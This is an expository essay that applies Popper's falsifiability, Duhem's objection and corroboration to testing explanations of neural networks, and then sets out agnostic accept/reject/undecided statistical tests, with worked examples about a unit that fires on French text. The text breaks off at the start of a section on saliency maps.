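# Popper's falsifiability and the evaluation of explanations of learned models

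## What Popper said about testing, and what an explanation of a model claims

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, "it will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable, but "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of empirical science in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), which he later translated into English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). His examples come mostly from physics, but people who study neural networks also propose hypotheses, about why a program gives the outputs it gives. After a test, they too have to decide whether to keep the hypothesis for now, reject it as false, or suspend judgement. Which decision the test justifies depends a good deal on the logical form of the hypothesis.

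### Learned models

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, a program that learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs starts with arbitrary numbers, called weights. A training procedure runs labelled photographs through the program, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the program sorts new photographs well. What it has learned is in the weights, but there are several million of them, and a person can tell almost nothing from reading them.

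The learned models that people most want explained are usually neural networks. A network consists of small units, or neurons, stacked in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through some simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ such a unit computes

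a = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result, a, is the unit's activation on that input. A unit with weights 2 and −4 and constant 1 has an activation of 3 on the input (3, 1), since 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. On the input (1, 1) the sum is −1, so the activation is 0. Researchers say the unit fires on (3, 1) and stays silent on (1, 1).

A layer of a thousand units turns an input into a thousand activations, which we can treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of units. Sometimes a combination tracks something recognisable, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, when no single unit does. Inputs and outputs vary between models. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a label, while a language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come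 next.

Networks are well suited to study because a researcher can both read and overwrite every activation. She can set a unit to zero, copy in its activation from another input, or grey out a corner of the picture before the network receives it. A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and removing or replacing a part is called ablation. A control is a comparison in which the supposed cause is absent. If ablating unit 512 badly damages the model's French, the obvious control is to ablate another unit in the same layer and see how much damage that does.

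A circuit is a set of units in a network, together with the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. The researcher might support the claim by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour remains. The explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. Explanations need testing because many sound right but are false of the network.

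### Why one black swan outweighs any number of white ones

In section 12 Popper describes explanation as a kind of deduction. His example is a thread that can bear one pound and breaks when someone hangs two pounds on it. To explain the break is to deduce "this thread will break" from a universal law (threads break under loads above their tensile strength) and the facts about this thread and this load, which he calls initial conditions. An explanation of a unit in a network has much the same form. The law is the hypothesis that unit 512 fires whenever the input is French, and the initial condition is that the next input is a page of Flaubert in French. Together they imply that unit 512 will fire on that page, which the researcher tests by running the network.

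Suppose the unit stays silent. Write t for the hypothesis together with the initial conditions, and p for the prediction. Since p follows from t, and p is false, t is false. Logicians call this step *modus tollens*, and section 18 of the book gives it in symbols as

((t → p) · p̄) → t̄,

where the bar means "not" and the point means "and". If the unit does fire, no such step is available. A false hypothesis has any number of true consequences, so the truth of p leaves t open. A unit that fires on any text with accented letters in it would have fired on Flaubert too.

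No number of observed white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white, but a single black swan contradicts it. In section 6 Popper calls this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. He traces it to the form of universal statements, which can never be derived from statements about particular things but can be contradicted by one of them.

In the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper rejects the idea that a principle of induction lets a long run of successes support a hypothesis. Such a principle would license inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he judges its difficulties insurmountable. The principle would itself be a universal statement, so justifying it from experience would require a further principle of induction, which would require another, and so on. Nor could scientists treat it as an ordinary hypothesis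 open to refutation. Popper points out in section 79 that if the principle licensed accepting a theory that later failed, the failure would refute the principle too, by *modus tollens*, so every advance in science would refute it again. Calling theories "probably true" instead of "true" doesn't help, because the principle that assigns the probabilities also needs a justification.

Popper therefore dropped the demand that science verify its theories and required only that experience could refute them. Section 21 gives the exact definition. A theory's potential falsifiers are all the conceivable reports of particular observable events, true or false, that contradict it, and a theory is falsifiable if it has any. The more potential falsifiers it has, the more it conveys about the world. Popper meant falsifiability to separate empirical claims from others, and complained in later footnotes about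 readers who took it for a test of whether a sentence has meaning. An unfalsifiable claim can be meaningful and even true.

### "All" and "some"

In Section 13, Popper distinguishes strictly universal statements from numerically universal ones. The strictly universal statement "All harmonic oscillators have at least a certain minimum energy" covers every oscillator at any place and time, so no list could include them all. The numerically universal statement "No human being now living on the earth is taller than eight feet" covers a finite population, and given enough time somebody could measure everyone. Popper classes numerically universal statements with singular ones because each amounts to a long conjunction of statements about individuals, which can be verified by checking every case.

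Formal logic writes both statements as "for every x, if x is F then x is G", which hides the difference between them. According to *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015), Popper thought this was why the logical empiricists, who wanted to build the theory of science on modern symbolic logic, overlooked or rejected the distinction. In his view, they tended to accept only the distinctions they could comfortably express in its symbols.

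Some claims about networks are strictly universal and others only numerically universal, and sometimes the classification is a matter of choice. A network with ten on-off switches for input has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A claim about all of them is numerically universal, and a laptop can check it in a moment. A language model that has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time also has a finite number of full-length inputs, but there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them. Popper held that argument cannot settle whether the laws of nature are strictly or only numerically universal, and that scientists do best to agree to treat them as strictly universal. The same agreement makes sense for the language model, because no feasible set of tests will verify a claim about everything it might read.

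Strict statements, in Popper's usage, contain no proper names, but a claim about unit 512 of one particular network seems to contain one. Section 14 suggests a way to remove it. "Pasteurized" can mean "treated as Louis Pasteur advised", which refers to an individual, but it can also be defined without a name, as "heated to 80 degrees centigrade and kept there for ten minutes". A network can be defined without a name too, because a list of weights and a recipe for combining them specify it completely. Whatever is true of unit 512 is therefore true on any machine that uses those weights and that recipe.

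Existential statements, which Popper discusses in section 15, are the reverse case. One white raven verifies "There are white ravens", but no number of reports of black ravens contradicts it, because a white one may live where nobody has looked. Negating a strictly universal statement always produces an existential one, so denying that all ravens are black means asserting that a non-black raven exists. The two kinds of statement are therefore symmetrical in pure logic, as Popper admits. The asymmetry arises because scientists test claims against reports of particular events, which can only refute a universal claim and only verify an existential one.

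Popper counted bare existential claims, such as "element 72 exists", as non-empirical because no failed search can refute them. This seems to exclude chemists' predictions of undiscovered elements from gaps in the periodic table, but Popper answered with the example of hafnium, element 72. Attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from atomic theory. The claim that element 72 exists and has these properties belonged to a theory that could be shown to be wrong, and an existential claim embedded in such a theory can add to what the theory rules out.

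The same point applies to networks. No number of failed searches can refute the claim "Some direction in this layer carries the fact that Paris is the capital of France", because a layer has infinitely many directions. The claim becomes testable when a researcher specifies how to find the direction and what will happen when the activations are moved along it. "Some single unit carries the fact" is testable without these additions, because a layer has a limited number of units and a researcher can try them all.

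### What it takes to refute something

Popper treats falsifiability as a matter of logic and falsification as an event, for which he gives separate rules in section 22. A few stray reports that contradict a theory do not yet falsify it. Scientists should take it as falsified only when they find a reproducible effect that refutes it, and when a modest, testable hypothesis describing that effect has passed its tests. To refute "all ravens are black", for example, it is enough that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo, where anybody can go and look. When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked how often an effect must recur to count as reproducible, Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur at all, so long as others could check it.

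Observations of a network are easy to repeat, because the same weights and input give the same activation, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness. Finding the general pattern behind a counterexample takes more work. Suppose unit 512 does not activate on one French paragraph that happens to be in capital letters. "Unit 512 does not activate on French in capitals" is then a falsifying hypothesis in the sense of Popper's section 22, and the researcher can test it on fifty new paragraphs. If it holds up, she knows where the claim that the unit activates on all French text fails, as well as that it is false.

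Popper calls the observation reports used in tests basic statements. Section 28 says that they state that an observable event is occurring in a particular region of space and time. "On this input, unit 512 had activation zero" has this form. Popper denies that perception guarantees such statements. Even "here is a glass of water" goes beyond what a person sees, because "glass" and "water" imply regular behaviour that no single observation can show. One can test any basic statement further by deducing consequences from it and testing those, and this process has no natural end.

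Popper says in sections 29 and 30 that investigators stop testing because they decide to. They stop at statements that are easy to check and on which they expect to agree, and they can always reopen the matter. He compares them to a jury, which settles a question of fact under rules of procedure. The court then applies the law to the verdict, which may still be wrong. He also compares science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, deep enough to support it for now.

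For a neural network, most of these decisions are easy, since everyone can print the same activation. The hard ones are about what the explanation's terms cover, such as whether a Montreal pop song with an English chorus is a French text, or whether an activation of 0.02 counts as firing. Two researchers with identical printouts can disagree about whether a counterexample exists, so they should settle such questions before the run.

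### Duhem's objection

*Modus tollens* refutes t, which always includes more than the hypothesis. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had made this difficulty well known in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist who tests a law also relies on the theory of the instruments, on assumptions about what can be neglected, and on much other physics. When the prediction fails, the physicist can deduce that either the law or something else the test relied on is false, but not which.

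Experiments on networks often test a claim together with such auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain circuit does the model's addition. She sets every activation in the circuit to zero, and the model still adds. The circuit may not do addition, but she also assumed that zeroing the activations removes the information they carried, that no other part of the network would take over, and that her sums were a fair sample of the ones the model can do. Any of these assumptions may be false instead. The result would also have been ambiguous if the model had stopped adding, because zeroing could have disrupted the later layers by giving them inputs very unlike those they normally receive.

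Popper explicitly grants in section 18 that a failed prediction refutes the system as a whole and does not show which statement in it is false. He replies that the failure counts only against the parts of the system that the prediction depends on. If a researcher has added one new hypothesis to older ones that have stood up well, and only the new consequences fail, she may reasonably blame the new hypothesis. Beyond that, he says in a footnote, she relies on something like instinct, guided by further tests. He adds that big advances have often come from changing the assumption that seemed least in doubt, as when Einstein revised the notion of simultaneity.

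The rest of Popper's reply is a set of rules. Scientists can always rescue a favourite theory by adding a hypothesis, adjusting a definition, or doubting the experimenter. In section 20, Popper therefore accepts a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the system more testable. Pauli's exclusion principle meets this condition. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the contraction hypothesis of Fitzgerald and Lorentz, which reconciled older physics with the Michelson–Morley experiment but, he thought, had no testable consequences of its own. He later conceded that it had some, though fewer than Einstein's theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, scientists may respond to a failed prediction by revising the theory, dropping it for a rival, or keeping it and changing an auxiliary hypothesis, but in each case the change must aim at new falsifiable predictions.

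Under this rule, "The paragraph in capitals was not really French" is a bad excuse for unit 512, because it protects the hypothesis and predicts nothing. "The unit responds to lower-case letter patterns typical of French" is a good one, because it concedes part of the original claim and leads to a testable prediction that the unit will fire on nonsense words that look French.

These rules do not answer Duhem as a matter of logic, and are not meant to. They don't tell the researcher with the addition circuit which assumption failed, but she can test the assumptions one at a time. She can zero a random set of units of the same size and see whether addition survives, or replace the activations with ones from a different sum instead of zeros. Section 30 likewise describes experimenters as trying to make a test sensitive to one question and insensitive to all the others. If nobody has run those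 checks, a failed prediction is not enough to justify rejecting the hypothesis.

### Corroboration

Popper called a hypothesis that has passed its tests "corroborated". He wanted a term that did not prejudge whether passing tests makes a hypothesis more probable, and he regretted having accepted for a while the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's translation, "confirmation". He explains what corroboration involves in Chapter 10 of the book.

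For Popper, how well a theory is corroborated depends on how severe its tests were and whether the people running them were honestly trying to refute it. Agreement with the evidence is not enough because, as he remarks in section 82, it is easy to construct any number of theories compatible with a given stock of accepted observations. Researchers on networks do find incompatible explanations that pass the same tests. Counting favourable cases does not help much either. People have seen a great many black crows and have made far fewer measurements of the charge of the electron, yet Robert Millikan's value for the charge is better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, because it is exact and could easily have failed.

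A footnote to section 28 shows how easily a hypothesis can agree with observation. "All swans are white" implies that any given place contains either no swan or a white swan. This is true of nearly every place in the universe, because nearly every place has no swan, so "all swans are black" agrees with observation just as well. The same problem arises for unit 512. "Either this text is not French or the unit fires" is true of every English text whatever the unit does, so a test set of nine hundred English passages and a hundred French ones yields nine hundred agreements that don't test the hypothesis. If a unit is dead, meaning it never fires, every passage agrees with the claim that it fires only on French.

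Section 83 draws a conclusion that still surprises people: the better testable of two hypotheses is the less probable one. Let h₁ be "unit 512 fires on all French text and on nothing else" and h₂ "unit 512 fires on all French text". Since h₁ entails h₂, the rules of probability give

P(h₁ | e) ≤ P(h₂ | e)

for any evidence e. Yet h₁ rules out more, exposes itself to more tests, and can earn more credit by passing them. Anyone who wanted only high probability would do best to claim as little as possible. Palmists work on that principle. Popper concluded that degree of corroboration cannot be a probability, which set him against Carnap and John Maynard Keynes.

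Corroboration can also change over time, whereas truth does not. A hypothesis can be well corroborated by the tests up to Monday and refuted on Tuesday, and both appraisals are correct. In Section 84, Popper suggests attaching a subscript to every such appraisal to show which accepted observations it rests on. Later results can turn a good record into a bad one, but not the reverse, because scientists generally treat a well-tested refutation as final.

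### Which verdicts are Popper's

In section 3, Popper allows a test two outcomes. Either the predictions fail and the theory is falsified, or they hold and the theory has "for the time being, passed its test". Scientists never accept anything as proven in this scheme. They accept basic statements by decision, and they prefer some theories to others. In section 11, he says that someone who declares a scientific statement finally verified has retired from the game of science.

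He does name the third verdict, but only for a narrow case, which Section 27 describes as assertions whose logical form makes them untestable. Such an assertion can at best suggest a problem, and his examples are reports of sea serpents and, in mathematics, Fermat's problem. Science "suspends judgment" in these cases rather than calling the sailors liars or declaring that Fermat was wrong. This was sound advice about Fermat, since Andrew Wiles proved his theorem some sixty years later.

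Popper says less about tests that are carried out but settle nothing. In section 29 he says only that if the investigators accept no basic statement, the test "will have led nowhere". In section 80 he mentions experiments with an indifferent result, one that yields no clear decision, while dismissing a proposal to compute the probability of hypotheses from them. Hypotheses that nobody has tested are uncorroborated so far. Grouping untested, untestable and inconclusively tested claims together and suspending judgement on all of them is a natural step, but it goes a little beyond the book.

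Explanations of networks often need a rule for when to reject them, because researchers seldom mean "all" literally. If the supply of texts is unlimited, no finite run of observations strictly contradicts "Unit 512 fires on at least 95 per cent of French texts", since a bad run might be bad luck. Popper held that claims of this type become testable only when researchers adopt a rejection rule, and the statistical theory of tests that can end undecided is largely about such rules.

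### Salmon's objection

If a good test record does not make a hypothesis true or even probable, why rely on it? The American philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed this question hardest, notably in *Rational Prediction* (1981). Corroboration reports only on past tests, but people still have to make decisions about the future. An engineer, for example, must choose which equations to use when designing a bridge. If corroboration carries no information about the future, it gives her no reason to prefer the well-tested equations to a rival set that fits the same record but makes different predictions. If it does carry such information, then the step from the record to the future is inductive, and Popper is relying on the induction he rejected.

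Popper answers in a 1972 addendum to chapter 10 by separating belief from preference. Nobody can justify the belief that a theory is true or probably true, he argues, but one can sometimes justify preferring it to its competitors, given how they have all fared under criticism. He calls acting on the preferred theory "risky but rational", but says that trusting it to keep working is irrational, though such trust may be important for action. In section 79 he had already admitted to a metaphysical faith that the world contains regularities, and had said that practical action is hardly conceivable without that faith.

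David Miller, Popper's student and collaborator, took a harder line in *Critical Rationalism* (1994). He held that nobody has the good reasons for relying on a theory that Salmon was asking for, and that a rational choice does not require them. It requires only that the chosen course has survived criticism better than the alternatives. Miller's reply explains well why the engineer should drop equations that have already failed. It is less helpful in the case Salmon had raised, where two sets of equations have both survived but give different predictions for the next bridge.

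The objection seems to identify a real problem with explanations of networks. A bank is in the engineer's position if it keeps using a credit-scoring model because an explanation of the model passed every test last year. Its next applicants are new inputs, and the past tests don't prove that the explanation will hold for them. The problem disappears only for numerically universal claims, which cover a finite list of cases, after somebody has checked every case, since no future input then lies outside the list. For all other claims, accepting an explanation means preferring it for now and continuing to look for inputs on which it fails.

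### Three kinds of claim about a model

Everyday wording often hides the form of an explanation, especially when the explanation is about a single output. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and someone marks four hundred pixels around the ears and says that these pixels fixed the output. This sounds like a singular statement about one picture, but it could mean two things. It may mean that altering the marked pixels changes the label. One intervention can show this, but only for that way of altering them, since painting them grey and blurring them are different experiments. Or it may mean that the label stays "cat" whatever the remaining pixels are. If the picture has 10,000 pixels with 256 possible shades each, this stronger claim is numerically universal and covers 256⁹⁶⁰⁰ pictures, which is far too many to check one by one, though a single picture with the same marked pixels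 and a different label would refute it.

The claim that a direction "carries this fact" is also partly universal. A researcher can easily exhibit a direction, but to show that it carries the fact, they have to say what it should do across many prompts. The table lists each claim in its most natural reading and adds the small network with ten switches for comparison.

| Explanation | Logical form | What would verify it | What would refute it |
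|---|---|---|---|
| "This neuron fires on all and only French text" | Universal, over more texts than anyone can run | No feasible set of tests; survival only corroborates it | A repeatable case of French text that leaves the neuron silent, or of other text that makes it fire |
| "This network outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of its ten switches are on" | Numerically universal, over 1,024 inputs | A check of all 1,024 inputs | One input with the wrong output |
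| "Some direction in the network carries this fact" | Existential | One direction that passes a test agreed beforehand | No failed search; only a general result that rules out every direction, or the failure of a more specific claim about where the direction lies and what it does |
| "These pixels fixed this output" | Singular, about one image and one output | For "changing them changes the output": one intervention that does so. For "nothing else matters": a check or proof covering every setting of the other pixels | For "changing them changes the output": the agreed change leaves the output as it was. For "nothing else matters": one image with the same marked pixels and a different output |

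## Tests that can end in accept, reject or undecided

No finite run of observations strictly contradicts a claim about a proportion, such as the claim that unit 512 fires on at least 95 per cent of French texts. Popper knew this problem from physics and discussed it in a long chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he reads "the probability of heads is one half" as a claim about the proportion of heads in an endless sequence of throws. A thousand heads in a row can begin a sequence whose proportion of heads later settles at one half, so by his own definition the claim has no potential falsifiers, although physicists test such claims all the time.

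Under Popper's proposed rejection rule, physicists treat extremely improbable results as if the hypothesis prohibited them, and they refuse to attribute a reproducible effect to chance. Popper calls a rejection under this rule a "practical falsification" and says that it depends on a decision to adopt the rule. The rule does not specify how improbable a result has to be.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson were working on that question at the same time. In their theory, published in 1933, a researcher fixes in advance how often she is willing to reject a true hypothesis, say 5 per cent of the time, and then looks for the test that most often rejects false ones. Lehmann (1995), in *Neyman's Statistical Philosophy*, remarks that Neyman and Popper both replaced induction with testing within a couple of years of each other, and then ignored each other's work. He also writes that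 Popper dealt only with deterministic cases in 1934, which overlooks Popper's chapter on probability. Popper never let anyone accept a hypothesis because it had passed a test, while Neyman did, though by "accept" he meant only a decision to take one action rather than another.

### What "not rejected" leaves open

Suppose a researcher hypothesises that a quantity θ is at least zero, and measures it with an instrument whose errors follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1. The usual test rejects the hypothesis if the reading is below −1.64, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true. The test does not reject it at a reading of −0.5 or at a reading of 50, although the first is weak evidence either way and the second leaves no reasonable doubt that θ is positive. *Interpretable hypothesis tests* (Coscrato, Esteves and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example,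 and quotes a remark from 1963 that an unrejected hypothesis is in "a kind of limbo of suspended disbelief".

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. A high p-value does not reliably distinguish support for the hypothesis from an undecided result. In *Agnostic tests can control the type I and type II errors simultaneously*, Coscrato, Izbicki and Stern (2020) analysed infant mortality in 47 French-speaking provinces of Switzerland in 1888. For each of several social indicators, they tested the hypothesis that it has no effect on infant mortality. The p-value was 0.68 for agriculture and 0.70 for examination results, so an ordinary test rejects neither hypothesis. Their test allowed a third verdict and had at most a 20 per cent chance of accepting "no effect" when there was an effect of a specified size. It accepted "no effect"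 for agriculture but left examinations undecided, despite their higher p-value, because the data were less able to reveal an effect of examinations if there was one.

In *Tests of Statistical Hypotheses and Their Use in Studies of Natural Phenomena* (1976), Neyman found the phrase "do not reject H" cumbersome and distinguished the ordinary two-way choice from a "three-decision problem", in which one can accept H, reject H, or remain in doubt. The third option fits his view of research. In the abstract, reprinted in the Error Statistics blog post *Neyman* (2015), he describes research as a series of points at which one is "forced to pause and consider what to do next".

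One thing to do next is to collect more data. Abraham Wald built this into the test itself in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a description of a unit fails on 0.2 per cent of inputs or on 2 per cent. She draws inputs one at a time and after each one computes

Λ = P(results so far | 2 per cent) / P(results so far | 0.2 per cent).

If she wants both kinds of error to have a probability of about 5 per cent, she can use Wald's formulas to set the stopping points. She stops and chooses the higher rate when Λ reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, stops and chooses the lower rate when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps sampling. Each failure multiplies Λ by 10, and each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.998, or about 0.982. With no failures, she chooses the lower rate after 162 successes. With one failure, she needs 289 successes in all to choose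 the lower rate, and if a second failure comes before the 92nd success, she chooses the higher rate.

Wald's sequential test ends with probability one, so "keep sampling" is only a temporary answer. A researcher who runs out of money or inputs before the likelihood ratio Λ reaches either limit has to report Neyman's third verdict, undecided.

### A function with three values

Later statisticians gave the three-way choice a formal definition. An agnostic test of a hypothesis H is a function φ that assigns to each possible data set x the value 0 for accept, 1 for reject or ½ for undecided. An ordinary test is an agnostic test that never takes the value ½.

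The simplest way to build one starts from a confidence region, a set R(x) of values computed from the data by a method that captures the true value at least, say, 95 per cent of the time. The rule is

φ(x) = 0 if R(x) lies wholly inside H,
φ(x) = 1 if R(x) lies wholly outside H,
φ(x) = ½ otherwise.

For the instrument above, the 95 per cent region extends 1.96 on either side of the reading. The researcher accepts "θ is at least zero" on a reading of 50, rejects it on a reading of −3, and stays undecided on a reading of −0.5.

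This rule limits both kinds of error because each requires the region to miss the true value, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. If the researcher rejects H when it is true, the whole region lies outside H and so misses the true value. If she accepts H when it is false, the whole region lies inside H and again misses the true value.

An ordinary test cannot generally do this. When θ is just below zero, the readings are almost the same as when θ is zero, so a test that rejects at most 5 per cent of the time at zero rejects hardly more often just below it. With only two verdicts, the test fails to reject the false hypothesis on all the other readings, which is nearly 95 per cent of the time. With three verdicts, most of those readings fall under "undecided".

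Statisticians call the undecided outcome a type III error, alongside type I (rejecting a true hypothesis) and type II (accepting a false one). The name is a little misleading, since the researcher always knows when she has made this error and can often fix it with more data. But Coscrato and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the verdicts vary smoothly with θ, no test can keep the type I and type II error rates low at every θ and also become certain to reach the right verdict at every θ as the sample grows. If the true θ lies exactly on the boundary of H, the researcher should expect to stay undecided.

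### A description of a neuron, judged on a sample

Suppose a researcher wants to test the description "unit 512 fires on French text and on nothing else", or rather the weaker claim that this description is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. She draws inputs at random from a large collection, runs the network on them, and counts the exceptions. She then computes two one-sided 95 per cent bounds on the true failure rate. The upper bound is the rate at which she would see that many exceptions or fewer only 5 per cent of the time, and the lower bound is the rate at which she would see that many or more only 5 per cent of the time. She accepts the claim if the upper bound is at most 1 per cent, rejects it if the lower bound is above 1 per cent, and otherwise stays undecided. Together the bounds form a 90 per cent interval, but she can wrongly accept the claim only if the upper bound is below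 the true rate, and wrongly reject it only if the lower bound is above the true rate, so each error has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

With no exceptions in n inputs, the upper bound p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This bound is 0.99 per cent for n = 300 and 2.95 per cent for n = 100. The other bounds in the table come from the same binomial calculation.

| Inputs | Exceptions | Lower bound | Upper bound | "Wrong on at most 1%" | "Never wrong" |
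|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% | Accept | Undecided |
| 300 | 1 | 0.02% | 1.57% | Undecided | Reject |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 2.95% | Undecided | Undecided |
| 100 | 5 | 1.99% | 10.2% | Reject | Reject |

The smallest sample that can lead to acceptance is 299 inputs with no exceptions. A description that is wrong on 0.5 per cent of inputs comfortably satisfies the claim, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 random inputs without an exception. A plan to accept on at most one exception needs 473 inputs, and the researcher has to choose it beforehand. She cannot simply draw more inputs whenever she sees an exception, because these bounds, unlike Wald's limits, do not allow for repeated looks at the results, and stopping at a favourable moment raises the chance of error.

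The last column covers the strict claim, which a single exception refutes by logic alone. No sample can lead her to accept it, because the upper bound is still above zero even after a million inputs without an exception.

The results in the table apply only to the collection she sampled from. Suppose only 0.5 per cent of its texts are French, and unit 512 never fires. The description is then wrong on the French texts and right about all the others, so the claim "wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs" is true, and she has a 22 per cent chance of accepting it with a sample of 300. On a collection of French novels, the same description would be wrong every time. She would learn much more by sampling French and other texts separately and requiring a low failure rate in each. Exceptions found by deliberate search refute the strict claim, but they don't show how often the description fails on ordinary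 text.

Replacing "never" with "at most 1 per cent" is an example of what Coscrato and colleagues call a pragmatic hypothesis. Under the region rule, we can accept a hypothesis that picks out a single value, such as "the two averages are equal", only if the region is itself a single point. They therefore enlarge the hypothesis to include values that are practically the same, meaning values that the best possible guesser could hardly tell apart from the original one. The guesser is given a future observation produced by one of two values, each with probability one half, and the measure is how often the guesser can tell which value produced it.

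They applied the idea to CAMCOG, a questionnaire for assessing dementia, and tested whether different groups of people have practically the same average score. As the sample grew, the test rejected this hypothesis for healthy people compared with Alzheimer's patients and accepted it for healthy people compared with those with mild impairment. The comparison between mild impairment and Alzheimer's stayed undecided.

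By the same measure, whether a 1 per cent failure rate is close enough to "never" depends on how many inputs the description will be used on. A guesser trying to tell such a description from a perfect one succeeds 50.5 per cent of the time with one future input, barely better than a coin toss, but 82 per cent of the time with a hundred.

### Verdicts that fit together

Researchers usually test several related claims on the same data, and the verdicts ought to be consistent. Izbicki and Esteves (2015), in *Logical consistency in simultaneous statistical test procedures*, collect examples where they are not. In one, geneticists compared 188 people who had a drug-use disorder with 105 who did not. The p-value was 0.152 for the hypothesis that both groups have the same proportions of each genotype, and 0.069 for the hypothesis that they have the same proportions of each allele, or gene variant.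 At the 10 per cent level, the test rejects equal allele proportions but not equal genotype proportions, although groups with equal genotype proportions must also have equal allele proportions.

Esteves, Izbicki and colleagues (2016), in *The Logical Consistency of Simultaneous Agnostic Hypothesis Tests*, adapt the requirements to three verdicts:

- **Monotonicity.** If A implies B, the verdict on B must be at least as favourable as the verdict on A. Someone who accepts "wrong on at most 1 per cent" must accept "wrong on at most 2 per cent".
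- **Invertibility.** Accepting A goes with rejecting its negation, and being undecided about one goes with being undecided about the other.
- **Consonance.** Someone who rejects each of several hypotheses must reject the claim that at least one of them is true, and someone who accepts each of them must accept that they are all true.

Ordinary tests can meet all of these demands, but only in a trivial way. Izbicki and Esteves prove that, under mild conditions, such a test must start from a point estimate, a single best guess at the true value, and reject every hypothesis that excludes it. The test doesn't account for how much data there is. For example, if the estimate is the observed failure rate, a researcher who tries one input and finds no exception gets an estimate of zero and must accept that the description never fails.

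This result does not apply to agnostic tests. Esteves and colleagues prove that a set of agnostic tests meets all the demands in their strong form exactly when the rule above derives every verdict from the same region. That region can be a confidence region, so the tests can be consistent and still limit errors. The ordinary tests are the special case in which the region contains only a point estimate.

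Stern, Izbicki and colleagues (2017), in *Logically-consistent hypothesis testing and the hexagon of oppositions*, add that once a consistent test has decided two hypotheses, the verdict on any combination of them follows by ordinary logic. If the researcher accepts that the unit fires on French and rejects the claim that it stays silent on Italian, she must reject the conjunction without running another test. This does not work for undecided hypotheses. She can be undecided about a claim and about its negation, but she must still accept that one of them is true.

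Requiring a single region takes more inputs when there are many claims. Suppose she describes a hundred units and wants to accept that every description is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs. Separate 95 per cent bounds are not enough, because the chances of error add up over the hundred descriptions. One safe method gives each unit a hundredth of the permitted 5 per cent chance of error, or 0.05 per cent. Each description then needs 757 inputs without an exception, compared with 299 for a description tested alone.

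### Degrees of belief instead of verdicts

Bayesians may object to these tests. They start with a prior, a probability for each possible value before the data, and use the data to turn it into a posterior. Izbicki and Esteves note that many Bayesians think the whole posterior is more informative than any list of verdicts. If every failure rate for unit 512's description is equally probable at the start, the probability that it is at most 1 per cent is 95 per cent after 300 inputs without an exception and 0.06 per cent after five exceptions in 100. After 100 inputs without an exception it is 64 per cent, which is more informative than a verdict of "undecided".

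Under the same prior, the strict claim that the failure rate is exactly zero has probability zero, however many inputs pass. If the researcher instead gives this claim a starting probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the possible failure rates, the same 300 inputs raise its probability to 99.7 per cent. Popper argued in an appendix to his book that every strictly universal law has probability zero in an infinite universe, which gave him a further reason to deny that corroboration is a probability. A Bayesian can start above zero, but then has to defend the starting value.

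Popper had another argument, which does not depend on infinite universes. Someone throws a fair die and reports that the number is even. The report raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3. It therefore supports the first hypothesis and undermines the second, yet the second is still more probable. If corroboration were probability, the undermined hypothesis would be better corroborated. The example shows that support and probability are different, but it is less damaging to Bayesians than Popper thought, because they can measure support by the change in probability.

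The practical reply to the Bayesian is that people still have to decide what to do. An engineer who gives a hypothesis about a unit a probability of 64 per cent must still either switch the unit off or leave it on. Bayesians can reach a verdict by assigning a loss to each mistake. In Stern and colleagues' scheme, the loss is 1 for accepting a false hypothesis, a for rejecting a true one, and b for staying undecided. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, accepting above a probability of 90 per cent, rejecting below 10 per cent, and staying undecided in between gives the lowest average loss. The three probabilities for unit 512 then lead to accept, undecided and reject, the same verdicts as the bounds gave.

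Cut-offs of this kind can violate consonance. If a hundred independent descriptions each have a probability of 95 per cent, the researcher accepts each one, but the probability that they are all true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, so she rejects their conjunction. Reimann, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *Logical coherence in Bayesian simultaneous three-way hypothesis tests*, prove that changing the penalties for mistakes does not fix this in general. If each kind of mistake has a fixed penalty and there are at least three possible values, some probabilities will produce inconsistent verdicts. They also construct penalties that always produce consistent verdicts. These penalties depend on which values the data make most probable, and the resulting test is again a region rule, whose region consists of the most probable values.

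## Heatmaps that looked right whatever the model had learned

All of these tests need a hypothesis precise enough that someone can count its exceptions, but many explanations of image classifiers are pictures. A saliency map, for example, is a heatmap of the input image in which each pixel's brightness shows how much that pixel supposedly mattered to the network's output. If the network labels a photograph "cat" and the map is brightest around the ears, most people conclude that the network recognised the cat by its ears.

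### From gradients to a picture

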